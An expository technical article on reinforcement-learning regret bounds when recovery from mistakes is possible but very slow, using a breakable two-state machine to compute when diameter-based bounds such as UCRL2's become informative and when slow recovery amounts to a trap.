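# Regret bounds when recovery from mistakes is possible but very slow or costly

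## What regret bounds assume about recovery

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner repeatedly takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and observes the new state of its surroundings. A regret bound is a proven limit on how much reward the learner loses by not knowing the best way to act from the start. Nearly all regret bounds assume that the learner can get back from wherever a mistake takes it. In some environments this is true, but getting back takes a million steps, and it is then unclear how useful the bound is to someone who will run the learner for only ten thousand.

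### States, rewards and regret

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finite sets of states and actions. Taking action a in state s brings a reward, here always between 0 and 1, and moves the process to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These probabilities never change and depend only on the current state and action. The learner knows which states and actions exist, but it can learn the rewards and probabilities only by acting. Nobody resets the process to the start when things go badly.

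A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The optimal average reward, ρ*, is the highest average reward per step that any policy achieves when followed forever. It is a fair benchmark even for a learner that can use its whole history, because *Optimal Regrets in Markov Decision Processes* (Boone, 2024) shows that no use of history can beat the long-run average of the best policy.

Regret measures the learner against that optimum over a horizon of T steps, the period over which somebody judges it:

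regret(T) = T·ρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards that the learner actually collects, including those from its early mistakes. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) contrasts counting all these rewards with evaluating only the policy a learner ends up with. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. With linear regret, the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per step on average.

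### A machine that can break

An MDP with two states, Working and Broken, is enough to illustrate most of what matters about recovery. The learner starts in Working.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | careful | 0.9 | Working |
| Working | fast | 1 | Broken with probability 0.001, otherwise Working |
| Broken | any | r (normally 0) | Working with probability ε, otherwise Broken |

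Always playing "careful" earns 0.9 per step. Always playing "fast" alternates between about 1,000 steps at reward 1 and about 1/ε steps at reward 0 while waiting for the repair, so it averages 1000/(1000 + 1/ε) per step. If a repair takes ten steps, "fast" averages 0.99 and is the better policy. The two policies earn the same when a repair takes about 111 steps. If ε is one in a million, "fast" averages about 0.001, so "careful" is best and ρ* is 0.9.

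All actions have the same effect in the Broken state, so even a better learner could not repair the machine faster.

### Diameter and traps

Whether a learner can undo a mistake depends on which states it can reach afterward. An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second in finite expected time. This condition is fairly weak because it requires only one such policy per pair. The repair example meets it whenever ε > 0, even though "careful" never leads to Broken.

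Jaksch and colleagues attached a number to the idea, which they call the diameter:

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of [ min over policies π of E(steps from s to s′ under π) ]

For each ordered pair of states, the formula takes the smallest average number of steps in which any policy can get from the first to the second. The diameter D is the largest of these averages. In the repair example, the quickest way from Working to Broken is to play "fast" every time, which takes 1,000 steps on average, and the way back takes 1/ε. If ε is one in a million, D is a million. The diameter does not depend on rewards, and it is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating.

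If ε is zero, no policy leads from Broken back to Working, so D is infinite and the best achievable average reward from Broken drops from 0.9 to 0. Broken is then a trap, meaning a state or set of states that no policy can leave and in which the best achievable average reward is lower than it was before entering it.

An MDP can have an infinite diameter without containing a trap. Suppose the machine (with ε above zero again) arrives in a crate, and every action in the new state Crated unpacks it. Nothing leads back to Crated, so D is infinite, but the learner loses nothing in the long run. An MDP like this, which is communicating except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good, is called weakly communicating. Its optimal average reward is the same from every starting state. This no longer holds when there is a trap, which is why Bartlett and Tewari (2009) restrict *REGAL* to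 weakly communicating MDPs. They point out that in a general MDP, the learner might find itself in a state from which it cannot reach the highest-reward states.

### Why a learner needs some way back

Multi-armed bandits, the simplest learning problems, have only one state. A learner that tries a poor action loses the difference in reward for one step and is then free to choose again. In an MDP, a poor action may also move the learner to a worse state. Jaksch and colleagues write that exploration may take the learner into a "bad part" of the MDP, from which it may need up to D steps to return to a "good part". Each exploratory mistake can therefore lose up to D steps' worth of reward, which is the intuitive reason D appears in the bounds.

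They write only that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds, which is a little too strong if taken literally, given the crate. But some assumption about recovery is certainly needed, and Wang and Si (2026) give a short proof in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*. Their example has a starting state and two end states that no action can leave. One end state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. There are two versions of the example, and in each a different one of the two available actions leads to the good end state. The learner has no data when it chooses, so in at least one version it chooses wrongly with probability at least one half, and its expected regret there is at least about half a point per step, for ever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics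 via Asking for Help*.

Wang and Si attribute this learner's failure to its passing through the deciding state only once. In the repair example, the learner can play "fast" hundreds of times before anything goes wrong, but when ε is zero the extra chances do not help. Compare the machine with one that is identical except that "fast" never breaks it. On the unbreakable machine, ρ* is 1 and every careful step loses 0.1, so a learner with sublinear regret there must go on playing "fast" without limit. The two machines look the same until the first break, so the same learner will also go on playing "fast" on the breakable machine. It will eventually break that machine permanently and lose 0.9 at every step from then on, which means no learner has sublinear regret on both machines.

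A learner that always plays "careful" has zero regret on the breakable machine but loses 0.1 per step forever on the twin. Traps rule out a guarantee that covers a class of MDPs including both those where the untried action is dangerous and those where it is harmless. A regret bound is this kind of guarantee, because the learner does not know which MDP it faces.

The conclusion holds well beyond MDPs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on learning in almost arbitrary environments, shows that sublinear regret can't be guaranteed in general because the learner can get stuck in traps. It then proves that sublinear regret is achievable if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the way the learner discounts future reward meets some minor conditions.

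The assumption comes in several forms. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) assumes that it is "always possible to recover when taking a wrong action once", and formally requires the MDP to be communicating. Plaut and colleagues list two alternatives. Someone outside may reset the learner periodically, or the theorist may redefine regret to compare the learner with the best anyone could do from its current state. Redefining regret this way seems to me to give up on the question. A learner that has permanently broken the machine would count as performing perfectly from then on, because nothing it does in Broken makes any difference.

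### Why an optimistic learner tries "fast"

UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm by Jaksch and colleagues, has a regret bound proportional to D. It constructs the set of MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data so far, picks the one that offers the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that MDP. It revises the set and chooses again when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled.

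On the repair example this leads straight to "fast". After n careful steps, each paying 0.9, the highest plausible reward for "careful" is

0.9 + √( 7·ln(2SAt/δ) / 2n ), or 1 if that is smaller,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the current step, and δ is the probability of failure that the user tolerates. With two states, two actions and δ at 0.1, this figure drops below 1 after about 4,500 careful steps. An action that the learner has never tried still has a highest plausible reward of 1. So even if UCRL2 happens to begin with "careful", it switches to "fast" at the first revision after that point.

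The learner keeps using "fast" after the first try because each safe use pays 1 and confirms the favourable estimate. On average, there are about a thousand uses before the first break. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) explains that UCRL-type algorithms assign the maximum reward to any state they have never visited. Until the machine breaks, the learner therefore treats Broken as a state that might pay 1 per step. The prospect of Broken doesn't deter it, and it learns how much reward a break loses by breaking the machine.

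The comparison with the harmless twin applies to UCRL2 and to any other learner whose regret is sublinear on both machines, however cautiously it begins. When repairs are quick, trying "fast" is also right, because "fast" may be the better policy.

### How long "finite" can be

When ε is one in a million, the MDP in the repair example is communicating and D is finite, so the assumption holds and UCRL2's bound applies. If ε is zero instead, there is a trap and the bound does not apply. But if the machine breaks with 10,000 steps left, the learner has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a repair in the first case and no chance in the second. The two machines therefore behave almost identically over that period, even though the theory's main distinction separates them.

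Requiring D to be finite ensures that recovery is possible but doesn't limit how long it takes. Jaksch and colleagues note that D can be arbitrarily large when some states are hard to reach under any policy. A theorem that holds for every finite D therefore covers both a machine that repairs itself in ten steps and one that takes longer than a human lifetime.

Slow recovery also affects what regret measures. Suppose the learner starts in Broken, with ε at one in a million and T at 10,000. Even someone who knew every probability in advance would collect almost no reward and have an expected regret of nearly 9,000, because regret is measured against 0.9 per step regardless of the starting state. Jaksch and colleagues note in a footnote that the highest expected total reward over T steps may differ from T·ρ* by an amount of order D. This difference is negligible when T is far larger than D,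 but when T is smaller, a large regret may reflect a bad starting state more than the learner's actions.

A transition is near-irreversible if some policy can undo it, but only in an expected time comparable to the horizon or longer. Because this definition depends on the horizon, breaking the machine is near-irreversible for a learner judged over 10,000 or a million steps, but a temporary setback for one judged over a trillion.

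## Computing when a diameter-based bound starts to say something

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret after T steps cannot exceed T. An upper bound of T or more is therefore vacuous, because any learner would satisfy it. A bound that grows with the diameter becomes informative only at long horizons, and for UCRL2 it is easy to calculate how long the horizon must be.

### How D enters the UCRL2 bound

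Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2 satisfies the following for every starting state and every T > 1:

regret(T) ≤ 34·D·S·√( A·T·ln(T/δ) )

UCRL2 does not take D as an input, but evaluating its regret guarantee requires D or an upper bound on it.

D comes in through the way UCRL2 plans. At each revision it computes an optimistic value uᵢ(s) for every state s. This is the most reward that anyone could expect to collect in i steps from s if they could choose both the actions and the most favourable rewards and transition probabilities that the data still allow. The computation starts from u₀(s) = 0 and repeats

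uᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ r̃(s,a) + max over plausible p of Σ p(s′)·uᵢ(s′) ]

where r̃(s,a) is the highest plausible reward and the sum runs over next states s′.

The optimistic values of any two states x and y differ by at most D, provided the true MDP is among the plausible ones, which holds with high probability. A learner in y can take the fastest route to x and then follow the best plan from there. Reaching x takes at most D steps on average, and each step loses at most 1 in reward, so the value of y is at least the value of x minus D. The same argument holds with x and y swapped.

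The next part of the proof turns regret into estimation error. The optimistic model offers an average reward at least about as high as ρ*, so the regret between two revisions is at most roughly the amount by which UCRL2 overestimates its own policy. Leaving aside errors in the rewards, which matter less, one use of action a in state s adds

Σ ( p̃(s′) − p(s′) )·u(s′)

to the overestimate, where p̃ is the optimistic guess and p the truth. After n earlier uses of the action, UCRL2 accepts any probabilities whose total distance from the observed frequencies, summed over next states, is at most √(14·S·ln(2At/δ)/n). Both p̃ and p meet this condition, so they differ by at most twice that distance. Subtracting a constant from all the values changes nothing, so one can centre them and have none further than D/2 from zero. Each use therefore adds at most

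D·√( 14·S·ln(2At/δ) / n )

A given statistical error matters more when recovery is slower. If D is a million, an error of 0.001 in the probability that "fast" breaks the machine can shift the estimated value of using "fast" once by up to 1,000 units of reward, although that use yields a reward of only 1.

The last step is to add up the 1/√n terms, which total at most (√2 + 1)·√(S·A·T) over T steps and all S·A state-action pairs. Multiplying this by D·√(14·S·ln(2AT/δ)) gives the theorem's factor of D·S·√(A·T). One √S comes from the number of next states, and the other from the number of states to learn about. Random variation in the state transitions adds smaller terms, also proportional to D.

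### The first informative horizon

The bound is below T when 34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)) < T. Squaring both sides and dividing by T gives

T > 34²·D²·S²·A·ln(T/δ)

T appears on both sides, but the logarithm changes so slowly that a few rounds of substitution are enough to find T. In the repair example, S and A are both 2, so 34²·S²·A is 1,156 × 8 = 9,248. With δ at 0.05, ln(T/δ) is ln(20T).

The first case is D = 1,000, the smallest diameter the machine can have, because getting from Working to Broken takes 1,000 steps on average however quick the repair is. The condition becomes T > 9.248×10⁹·ln(20T). Trying T = 10¹¹ on the right-hand side gives 9.248×10⁹ × 28.3 ≈ 2.62×10¹¹. Substituting that value gives 2.71×10¹¹, and repeating the step gives the same value to three significant figures.

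If repairs take a million steps, D² is a million times larger and the condition becomes T > 9.248×10¹⁵·ln(20T). It holds once T exceeds about 4.03×10¹⁷, where the logarithm is about 43.5.

| D | Bound falls below T | At one step a second | Bound falls below 0.1·T | At one step a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7×10¹¹ steps | 8,600 years | 3.2×10¹³ steps | 1 million years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0×10¹⁷ steps | 13 billion years | 4.5×10¹⁹ steps | 1.4 trillion years |

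The second row slightly understates the number of steps needed. With million-step repairs, ρ* is 0.9, so the largest possible regret is 0.9·T, and the bound falls below that only at about 5×10¹⁷ steps.

A bound that has just dropped below T is still of little use, which is why the table also shows when it guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step. Jaksch and colleagues give a general formula for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average regret per step is at most c for any

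T ≥ 4·34²·(D²·S²·A/c²)·ln( 34·D·S·A/(δ·c) )

The formula does not have T on both sides, but it gives about twice as many steps as the exact solution in the table. Halving the tolerated loss c roughly quadruples the horizon.

With a ten-step repair, "fast" is the better policy, earning 0.99 per step, and always playing "careful" loses 0.09 per step by comparison. UCRL2 guarantees a smaller loss than that only after about 3.9×10¹³ steps, or 1.2 million years at one step a second. Until then, someone choosing by guarantees alone would do better to leave the machine on "careful" and not learn.

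At a horizon of 10,000 steps, with two states and two actions, D must be below 0.3 for the condition to hold. Moving from one state to another takes at least one step, so the bound is vacuous at that horizon for every MDP of this size, even those that allow immediate recovery from mistakes.

### Linear, square-root and logarithmic regret

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of T. It depends on the gap g, the difference between the best average reward and the second-best that any policy achieves. Fruit and colleagues put the bounds side by side. When the user sets δ to 1/(3T), the expected regret of UCRL is at most the smallest of

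- T
- 34·D·√( Γ·S·A·T·ln(3T²) ) + 1/3
- 34²·D²·Γ·S·A·ln(T)/g + C

Here Γ is the largest number of next states a single action can lead to. It is at most S, and in the repair example it is 2. C depends on how long policies in the MDP take to approach their long-run average reward, but not on T.

The bound therefore grows linearly in T at first, then with the square root of T, and finally with the logarithm of T. Fruit and colleagues say the linear phase ends after at most order D²·Γ·S·A steps, up to logarithmic factors. They report that the three phases also appear in experiments.

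The logarithmic bound does not help at short horizons, because it also contains D² and g is at most 1. The gap g determines the length of the middle phase, where the square-root bound is the smallest. Setting the second and third bounds equal (and ignoring C) shows that this phase ends after about 1/(4g²) times as many steps as the linear phase. With ten-step repairs, g is 0.09 and the factor is about thirty. With million-step repairs, the two policies earn 0.9 and 0.001, so g is about 0.9 and the factor is below 1. The bound then goes straight from linear to logarithmic, at about 4.2×10¹⁷ steps. Even this large gap between the policies hardly reduces the number of steps needed before the bound becomes informative.

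Some linear phase is unavoidable even without slow recovery. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves that regret in multi-armed bandits grows almost linearly at first, while the learner has too few observations to tell the actions apart. It warns that the logarithmic phase "may often be out of reach in applications", especially when there are many actions. The length of the linear phase in a bandit depends on how many actions there are and how similar they look, and in an MDP it also depends on how long it takes to travel between states.

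### What no algorithm can avoid

A regret bound can be vacuous because the analysis is loose or the algorithm is inefficient, in which case further research might produce an informative bound for the same horizon. It can also be vacuous because the problem is so hard that every algorithm would lose a large share of the reward over that horizon, which only a lower bound can establish.

Jaksch and colleagues have one. For any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20·log_A(S) and any T of at least D·S·A, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D on which

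expected regret ≥ 0.015·√( D·S·A·T )

The building block of this MDP has two states: Low, where every action pays 0, and High, where every action pays 1. From High, every action leads back to Low with probability q = 4/D. From Low, ordinary actions lead to High with the same probability q, but one good action does so with slightly higher probability q + h. A policy that uses only ordinary actions spends half its time in each state, so its average reward is 1/2. The good action raises the average to (q + h)/(2q + h). The full MDP contains about S/2 copies of the block, only one of which has a good action, and uses about half of the actions to link the copies.

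Jaksch and colleagues sketch why this is difficult in the short conference version of their paper. The learner has to find one good action among N candidates, where N is about S·A/4. The only evidence is how often each candidate leads to High, and telling q + h from q takes on the order of q/h² tries. Each try of an ordinary action loses on the order of h/q, because it lowers the chance of reaching High by h and a stay in High lasts 1/q steps on average. The whole search therefore loses about

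N · (q/h²) · (h/q) = N/h

A smaller h makes the search longer and increases the loss, until the search fills the entire horizon. That happens when N·q/h² is about T, so h is about √(q·N/T). The loss N/h is then about √(N·T/q). Since 1/q is D/4, this is of order √(D·S·A·T).

In this MDP, the learner makes many small mistakes, and each adds considerable regret because a slight difference in the chance of moving affects where the learner spends roughly the next D/4 steps. The bound reflects slow movement in general, not the regret from a single near-irreversible action such as breaking the machine.

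The theorem's lower bound on the loss, as a share of T, is 0.015·√(D·S·A/T). This is 1.5 percent at T = D·S·A, the shortest horizon covered, and it shrinks as T grows. With S = A = 10 and D = 1,000,000, the lower bound applies from 10⁸ steps, while the UCRL2 bound (with δ at 0.05) first falls below T at about 5.6×10¹⁹. At that horizon, the UCRL2 bound only limits the loss to about 100 percent of T, and the lower bound only guarantees that the learner loses at least 0.000002 percent in some MDP. Over the eleven orders of magnitude between these horizons, the two theorems together rule out almost no outcomes.

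A newer result is much stronger at short horizons. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) shows that for any algorithm there is an MDP with diameter at most D on which expected regret is at least T/4 for all T up to D·S·A/32. The result requires only two states and two actions, so it covers MDPs as small as the repair example. At that size, with D at a million, D·S·A/32 is 125,000. So if somebody plans to run a learner for 10,000 steps and knows only that the MDP has two states, two actions and a diameter of up to a million, no algorithm can guarantee that they will lose less than 0.25 per step on average.

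Both lower bounds concern a specially chosen MDP. Garivier and colleagues distinguish such results from those that hold for every problem. A particular machine can have a large diameter without causing the worst-case regret.

### How much of the wait comes from the analysis

For the machine with million-step repairs, difficulty is unavoidable for 125,000 steps, while the bound stays vacuous for 4×10¹⁷ steps. Some of this gap comes from the constant, because the proof rounds generously in several places. For instance, it doubles its main term to absorb the errors in the rewards. If the factor of 34² were replaced by 1, the threshold would drop from 13 billion years to about 9 million. If the factor of D² were also replaced by D, the threshold would be about 1.8×10⁸ steps, or under six years.

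A bound proportional to D·√T falls below T only after about D² steps, whereas one proportional to √(D·T), like the lower bound, does so after about D steps. Jaksch and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound has the right powers of D and S.

Their proof treats every step as if an error there could have consequences of size D, but large swings in value must be rare. On this machine, a break lowers the expected future reward by about 900,000, and it can happen only about once per million steps because the repair takes that long. Zamir and colleagues prove a general version: the variance in the value of the next state, summed over T steps, is of order D·T rather than D²·T when T is large. They use this to obtain a regret bound that becomes informative after a number of steps proportional to D, up to logarithmic factors, if the algorithm is given in advance a rough estimate of how much a bad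 starting state can reduce future reward.

A rough calculation shows that UCRL2 itself, as well as its analysis, does poorly on this machine. UCRL2 keeps trying "fast" as long as a model in which "fast" never breaks the machine is consistent with the data. The observed frequency of breaks is about 0.001, and moving that much probability from Broken to Working is a change of 0.002 in total distance. The harmless model therefore stays plausible while √(28·ln(80t)/n) is at least 0.002, which lasts for about 210 million uses of "fast". Those uses break the machine about 210,000 times. At a million steps per repair, the repairs take about 2×10¹¹ steps, or nearly 7,000 years at one step a second.

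The theorem therefore overstates the wait by a factor of about two million, though the machine would still spend those 7,000 years almost entirely broken. A learner that gave up "fast" for good after the first break would lose only about 900,000 in total, less than two weeks' worth of steps. It would also give up "fast" on machines that repair themselves in ten steps, where it should keep trying, so it can't replace UCRL2 in general. Still, the comparison shows that much of UCRL2's loss comes from requiring an amount of evidence that doesn't depend on how much is lost in gathering it.

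### Why a growth rate does not settle a fixed horizon

Papers often summarise a regret bound by its rate, leaving out constants and logarithms. A bound of 10⁹·√T is sublinear, so the average loss per step goes to zero, but the bound is larger than T until T reaches 10¹⁸. Knowing that regret is sublinear is therefore no use to someone with 10,000 steps unless they also know what multiplies the √T.

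An algorithm may attain the best possible rate only at very large T. Zamir and colleagues note that one earlier algorithm attains it only when T is at least H¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰, where H is the bias span, the difference in total reward under optimal play between starting in the best state and starting in the worst. With two states and two actions, S⁴⁰·A²⁰ alone is about 10¹⁸.

Asymptotic guarantees leave out more, because they don't limit regret over any fixed number of steps. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a number K(M) for each communicating MDP M, which sets the least regret possible for learners whose regret is asymptotically small in every MDP of the class. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) then answers a long-standing question about the limit by giving an algorithm whose regret is K(M)·log(T)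 + o(log(T)) in all of these MDPs. The second term can be anything that becomes negligible relative to log(T) as T goes to infinity. A learner that earned nothing for its first 10³⁰ steps and behaved perfectly afterwards would also meet this guarantee, since the regret from those steps doesn't grow with T.

Guaranteeing a good asymptotic rate sometimes increases regret over a finite horizon. Fruit and colleagues consider a learner that can collect a reward of 1/2 per step where it is, or try an action that might lead to a state with a reward of 1 per step. The action works with probability 1/D if that state is reachable and never works otherwise, and the learner does not know which is the case. To keep regret logarithmic when the state is unreachable, the learner can make only about ln(T) tries, but to find the state when it is reachable, it needs about D tries. It can do both only if ln(T)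 is at least about D, so T must be at least on the order of e^D, which has 435 digits for D = 1,000. Fruit and colleagues conclude that when an algorithm cannot have both guarantees, it should give up the asymptotic one and keep the finite-time one.

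## Testing whether slow recovery amounts to a trap

Even when no regret bound is informative at the horizon that matters, someone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate directly how much a mistake would lose. The test is to compare the recovery time with the number of steps left, T, when the machine breaks. If recovery takes much longer than T, the mistake loses almost as much as entering a trap would. If it takes much less, the loss is a small fraction of what a trap would take. (A learner that has to estimate the repair probability from experience faces a harder problem.)

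### Two machines that look alike until the first repair

Take two copies of the machine in the repair example. The repairable one leaves Broken with probability ε at each step, and the irreparable one never leaves it. Coupling, a standard technique in probability, runs both on the same random numbers. At every step, draw one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and apply these rules:

- A machine in Working on which the learner plays "fast" breaks if u is below 0.001.
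- The repairable machine, when in Broken, returns to Working if u is below ε.
- The irreparable machine, when in Broken, stays there whatever u is.

Each machine, taken alone, still has the right probabilities. Now put the same learner on both, with the same internal coin flips if it uses any. It receives the same states and rewards, and so takes the same actions, until the first step at which the repairable machine is in Broken and u is below ε. There are at most T such steps, so the probability that the two histories differ at all is at most

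1 − (1−ε)^T ≤ T·ε

With million-step repairs and 10,000 steps left, this gives the 1 percent mentioned earlier. The bound applies to every learner, including one that only tries to find out which machine it has.

The same argument limits the difference in reward. If the first repair comes at step t, the repairable machine can yield at most T − t more reward than the other from then on. Averaging over t gives an expected difference of at most ε·T²/2, which is 50 points over 10,000 steps.

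The same reasoning applies to MDPs with more than two states, where ε is the highest probability of leaving the bad region in one step, over all states in that region and all actions.

### How much one breakdown loses

While the machine is in Broken, the learner earns nothing where "careful" would have paid 0.9. After k steps, the machine is still in Broken with probability (1−ε)^k. Adding up over T steps, and assuming that the learner plays "careful" after a repair, gives

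expected loss = 0.9·(1 − (1−ε)^T)/ε

On the irreparable machine, the loss is 0.9·T. The ratio of the two losses is

(1 − (1−ε)^T)/(ε·T) ≈ (1 − e^(−x))/x, where x = ε·T = T/D

The last equality holds when a repair takes at least 1,000 steps, because D is then 1/ε. These are the figures for D = 1,000,000.

| Steps left (T) | T/D | Chance of a repair | Expected loss | Loss in a trap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
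| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 8,955 | 9,000 | 0.995 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 85,600 | 90,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 569,000 | 900,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 900,000 | 9,000,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 900,000 | 90,000,000 | 0.01 |

The loss from one breakdown, as a share of the loss from a trap, falls gradually as T grows relative to D, with no sharp change at T = D. The share is at least 90 percent while T is below about a fifth of D, and half when T is about 1.6 times D.

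Whether the ratio changes a decision depends on what there is to gain. It does not change the choice between "careful" and "fast". On both machines and at every horizon, the best plan for a planner who knows all the probabilities is to play "careful" until 106 steps are left and "fast" after that, because too little future reward then remains to be worth protecting.

But suppose that the owner can attempt a single upgrade, which permanently raises the reward for "careful" from 0.9 to 0.95 if it succeeds and breaks the machine if it fails. On the irreparable machine, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 5.3 percent, however many steps are left. On the repairable machine, the limit is also about 5.3 percent with 10,000 steps left, but it rises to 8 percent with a million and 85 percent with 100 million. Treating the repairable machine as a trap would therefore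 be right with 10,000 steps left but a serious error with 100 million.

The expected recovery time can be misleading if repair times vary more than they do here. Suppose that 99 out of 100 breakdowns are repaired after one step and the rest take 100 million steps on average. The mean is still about a million steps, and D is 100 million, so by either measure a breakdown looks like a trap when 10,000 steps are left. Yet the expected loss is only about 91, or 1 percent of the loss in a trap. A more reliable test is to cap the recovery time at T, take its expected value, and divide by T. If a repair always takes exactly a million steps, this ratio is 1 for every T up to D, so the breakdown is exactly equivalent to a trap over that range.

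Many papers discount future reward instead of fixing a horizon, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which replaces T. One breakdown then loses 0.9/(1 − γ(1−ε)) in discounted reward, compared with 0.9/(1−γ) for a trap. The ratio of the first loss to the second is about 1/(1+x), where x is now the effective horizon divided by D. If D is a million steps, the ratio is 0.99 at an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, 0.5 at a million and 0.01 at 100 million.

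### Where the comparison with a trap fails

Once T is several times D, the loss from one breakdown levels off at 0.9·D (900,000 on this machine), whereas the loss in a trap keeps rising with T.

With an open-ended horizon there is no single T to compare with D, and even a small chance of a long run can change the answer. Suppose the owner has a 99 percent chance of switching the machine off after 10,000 steps and a 1 percent chance of keeping it for 100 million. The expected loss is then about 909,000 on the irreparable machine and 18,000, or 2 percent as much, on the repairable one. The two machines lose nearly the same amount in 99 cases out of 100, but the rare long run accounts for almost all of the irreparable machine's expected loss.

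*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) calls an environment recoverable if switching to the optimal policy at any time regains most of the value. Every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the learner observes the state only partially, provided that the effective horizon grows without limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a longer horizon gives the optimal policy more time to recover. Under a fixed discount factor, the horizon stays the same and the condition would require recovery to become ever faster, so weakly communicating environments fail it. The same environment can therefore count as recoverable or not, depending only on how far ahead rewards matter to the learner.

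A repairable machine and a destroyed one also stop being equivalent if outside help can fix only the first. The diameter covers only what the learner's own actions can achieve. If a technician turns up with probability 0.001 per step and can mend the repairable machine, a breakdown with 10,000 steps left loses about 900 instead of 8,955. A machine that has burned down still loses 9,000. Someone applying the test should therefore ask why recovery is slow, because a missing spare part and a destroyed machine may give the learner the same experience for 10,000 steps, even though a technician could help only with the missing part.

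The table counts the regret from only one breakdown. A learner can enter a trap only once, but it can break the repairable machine again each time it returns to Working, losing up to 0.9·D per breakdown. Over 100 million steps, a learner that always plays "fast" breaks the machine about 100 times and has a regret of about 90 million, about the same as in a trap. Only a learner that starts avoiding breakdowns after one or a few of them can achieve the low ratio in the table's last row. By the rough calculation above, UCRL2 would need about 210,000 breakdowns. When T is well below D, repeated breakdowns hardly matter, because the machine must be repaired before it can break again.

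### How a benchmark can leave out the wait

Whether a long wait counts as a loss depends on the comparison. Regret as Jaksch and colleagues define it grows by 0.9 at every step of the wait, because the optimal policy, following its own path through the MDP, would still be in Working.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, instead compare the learner with the best that anyone could do from the states it actually reaches. One measure they use, due to Kakade, counts the steps at which the learner's policy is worth less than the optimal policy from the same state, by more than a chosen tolerance. They add a measure of their own, average loss. At each step t it takes

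V*(s_t) − (discounted reward the learner collects from step t to the end of the trial)

and averages the result over all steps. Here V*(s_t) is the highest expected discounted reward from the current state.

With γ at 0.9999 and million-step repairs, a learner could play "fast" until the machine breaks and "careful" ever after. By Kakade's measure, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, one for each use of "fast". It makes none during the wait for repair, because all actions are equally good in Broken and its plan for after the repair is correct. Its regret over the million steps after the break, however, is about 569,000.

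V* is 9,000 in Working and about 89 in Broken, so once the machine has broken, even the worst behaviour can fall short of V* by at most about 89. The drop from 9,000 to 89 counts toward average loss in the steps leading up to the break, but the wait afterwards adds nothing in expectation, apart from a small effect from cutting off the rewards at the end of the trial.

Jaksch and colleagues point out in a footnote that in the extreme case where γ is 0, any learner that maximises its immediate reward has zero regret by this standard, even if it never moves to the states where rewards are high. On the repair machine, that learner always plays "fast" and earns about 0.001 per step.

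Strehl and Littman judge a learner from the states it reaches because some early mistakes show no lack of skill. In a problem like "Heaven or Hell", the first choice is arbitrary, so penalising a wrong one would be a poor way to compare algorithms. They also point out that early mistakes are inevitable in an unknown environment and that discounting makes it impossible to recover from them, so no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal reward from the initial state.

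This is a good argument about comparing algorithms, but whoever owns the machine bears the loss whether or not the learner was to blame. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses a related standard, which requires only that the learner eventually act optimally from wherever it is. The paper notes that an agent that "commits suicide" on the first step meets this standard, but keeps it because it still requires a learner to make the best of whatever situation it ends up in.

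Like asymptotic regret guarantees, a policy's long-run average reward does not show how long recovery takes. Wang and Si prove that a policy can attain the best possible long-run average while its total reward over T steps falls behind T times that average by an amount that grows without limit.

For a decision over a fixed horizon, a better benchmark is the highest expected total reward over T steps from the actual starting state. Regret against this benchmark includes all the reward lost over those steps because the learner broke a working machine, but not the reward lost because the machine was already broken at the start.

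### The jump at zero exit probability

The expected reward over any fixed number of steps changes smoothly as ε goes to zero, but the long-run average does not. Starting from Broken, the best long-run average is 0.9 for every positive ε below about 0.009 (where "careful" is the better policy), but 0 when ε = 0.

The jump comes from letting T go to infinity before ε goes to zero. Over T steps, a learner that starts in Broken and plays "careful" after the repair averages about

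0.9·(1 − (1−e^(−x))/x), with x = T/D as before

This is 0.004 at x = 0.01, 0.33 at x = 1 and 0.89 at x = 100. If ε is fixed and T grows, x goes to infinity and the average approaches 0.9, but if T is fixed and ε shrinks to 0, x and the average both go to 0.

Mathematicians have studied such jumps for decades under the name of singular perturbations. *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, a survey by Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, gives a classic example by Schweitzer. A process with two states switches between them with probability ε/2 per step. For every positive ε it spends half its time in each state in the long run, but at ε = 0 it stays where it started. A perturbation is regular if its effect fades away as ε goes to zero, and singular if an arbitrarily small ε has a large effect. The survey also explains that this matters in practice because people usually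 estimate transition probabilities from data, and so analyse a slightly perturbed version of the true model.

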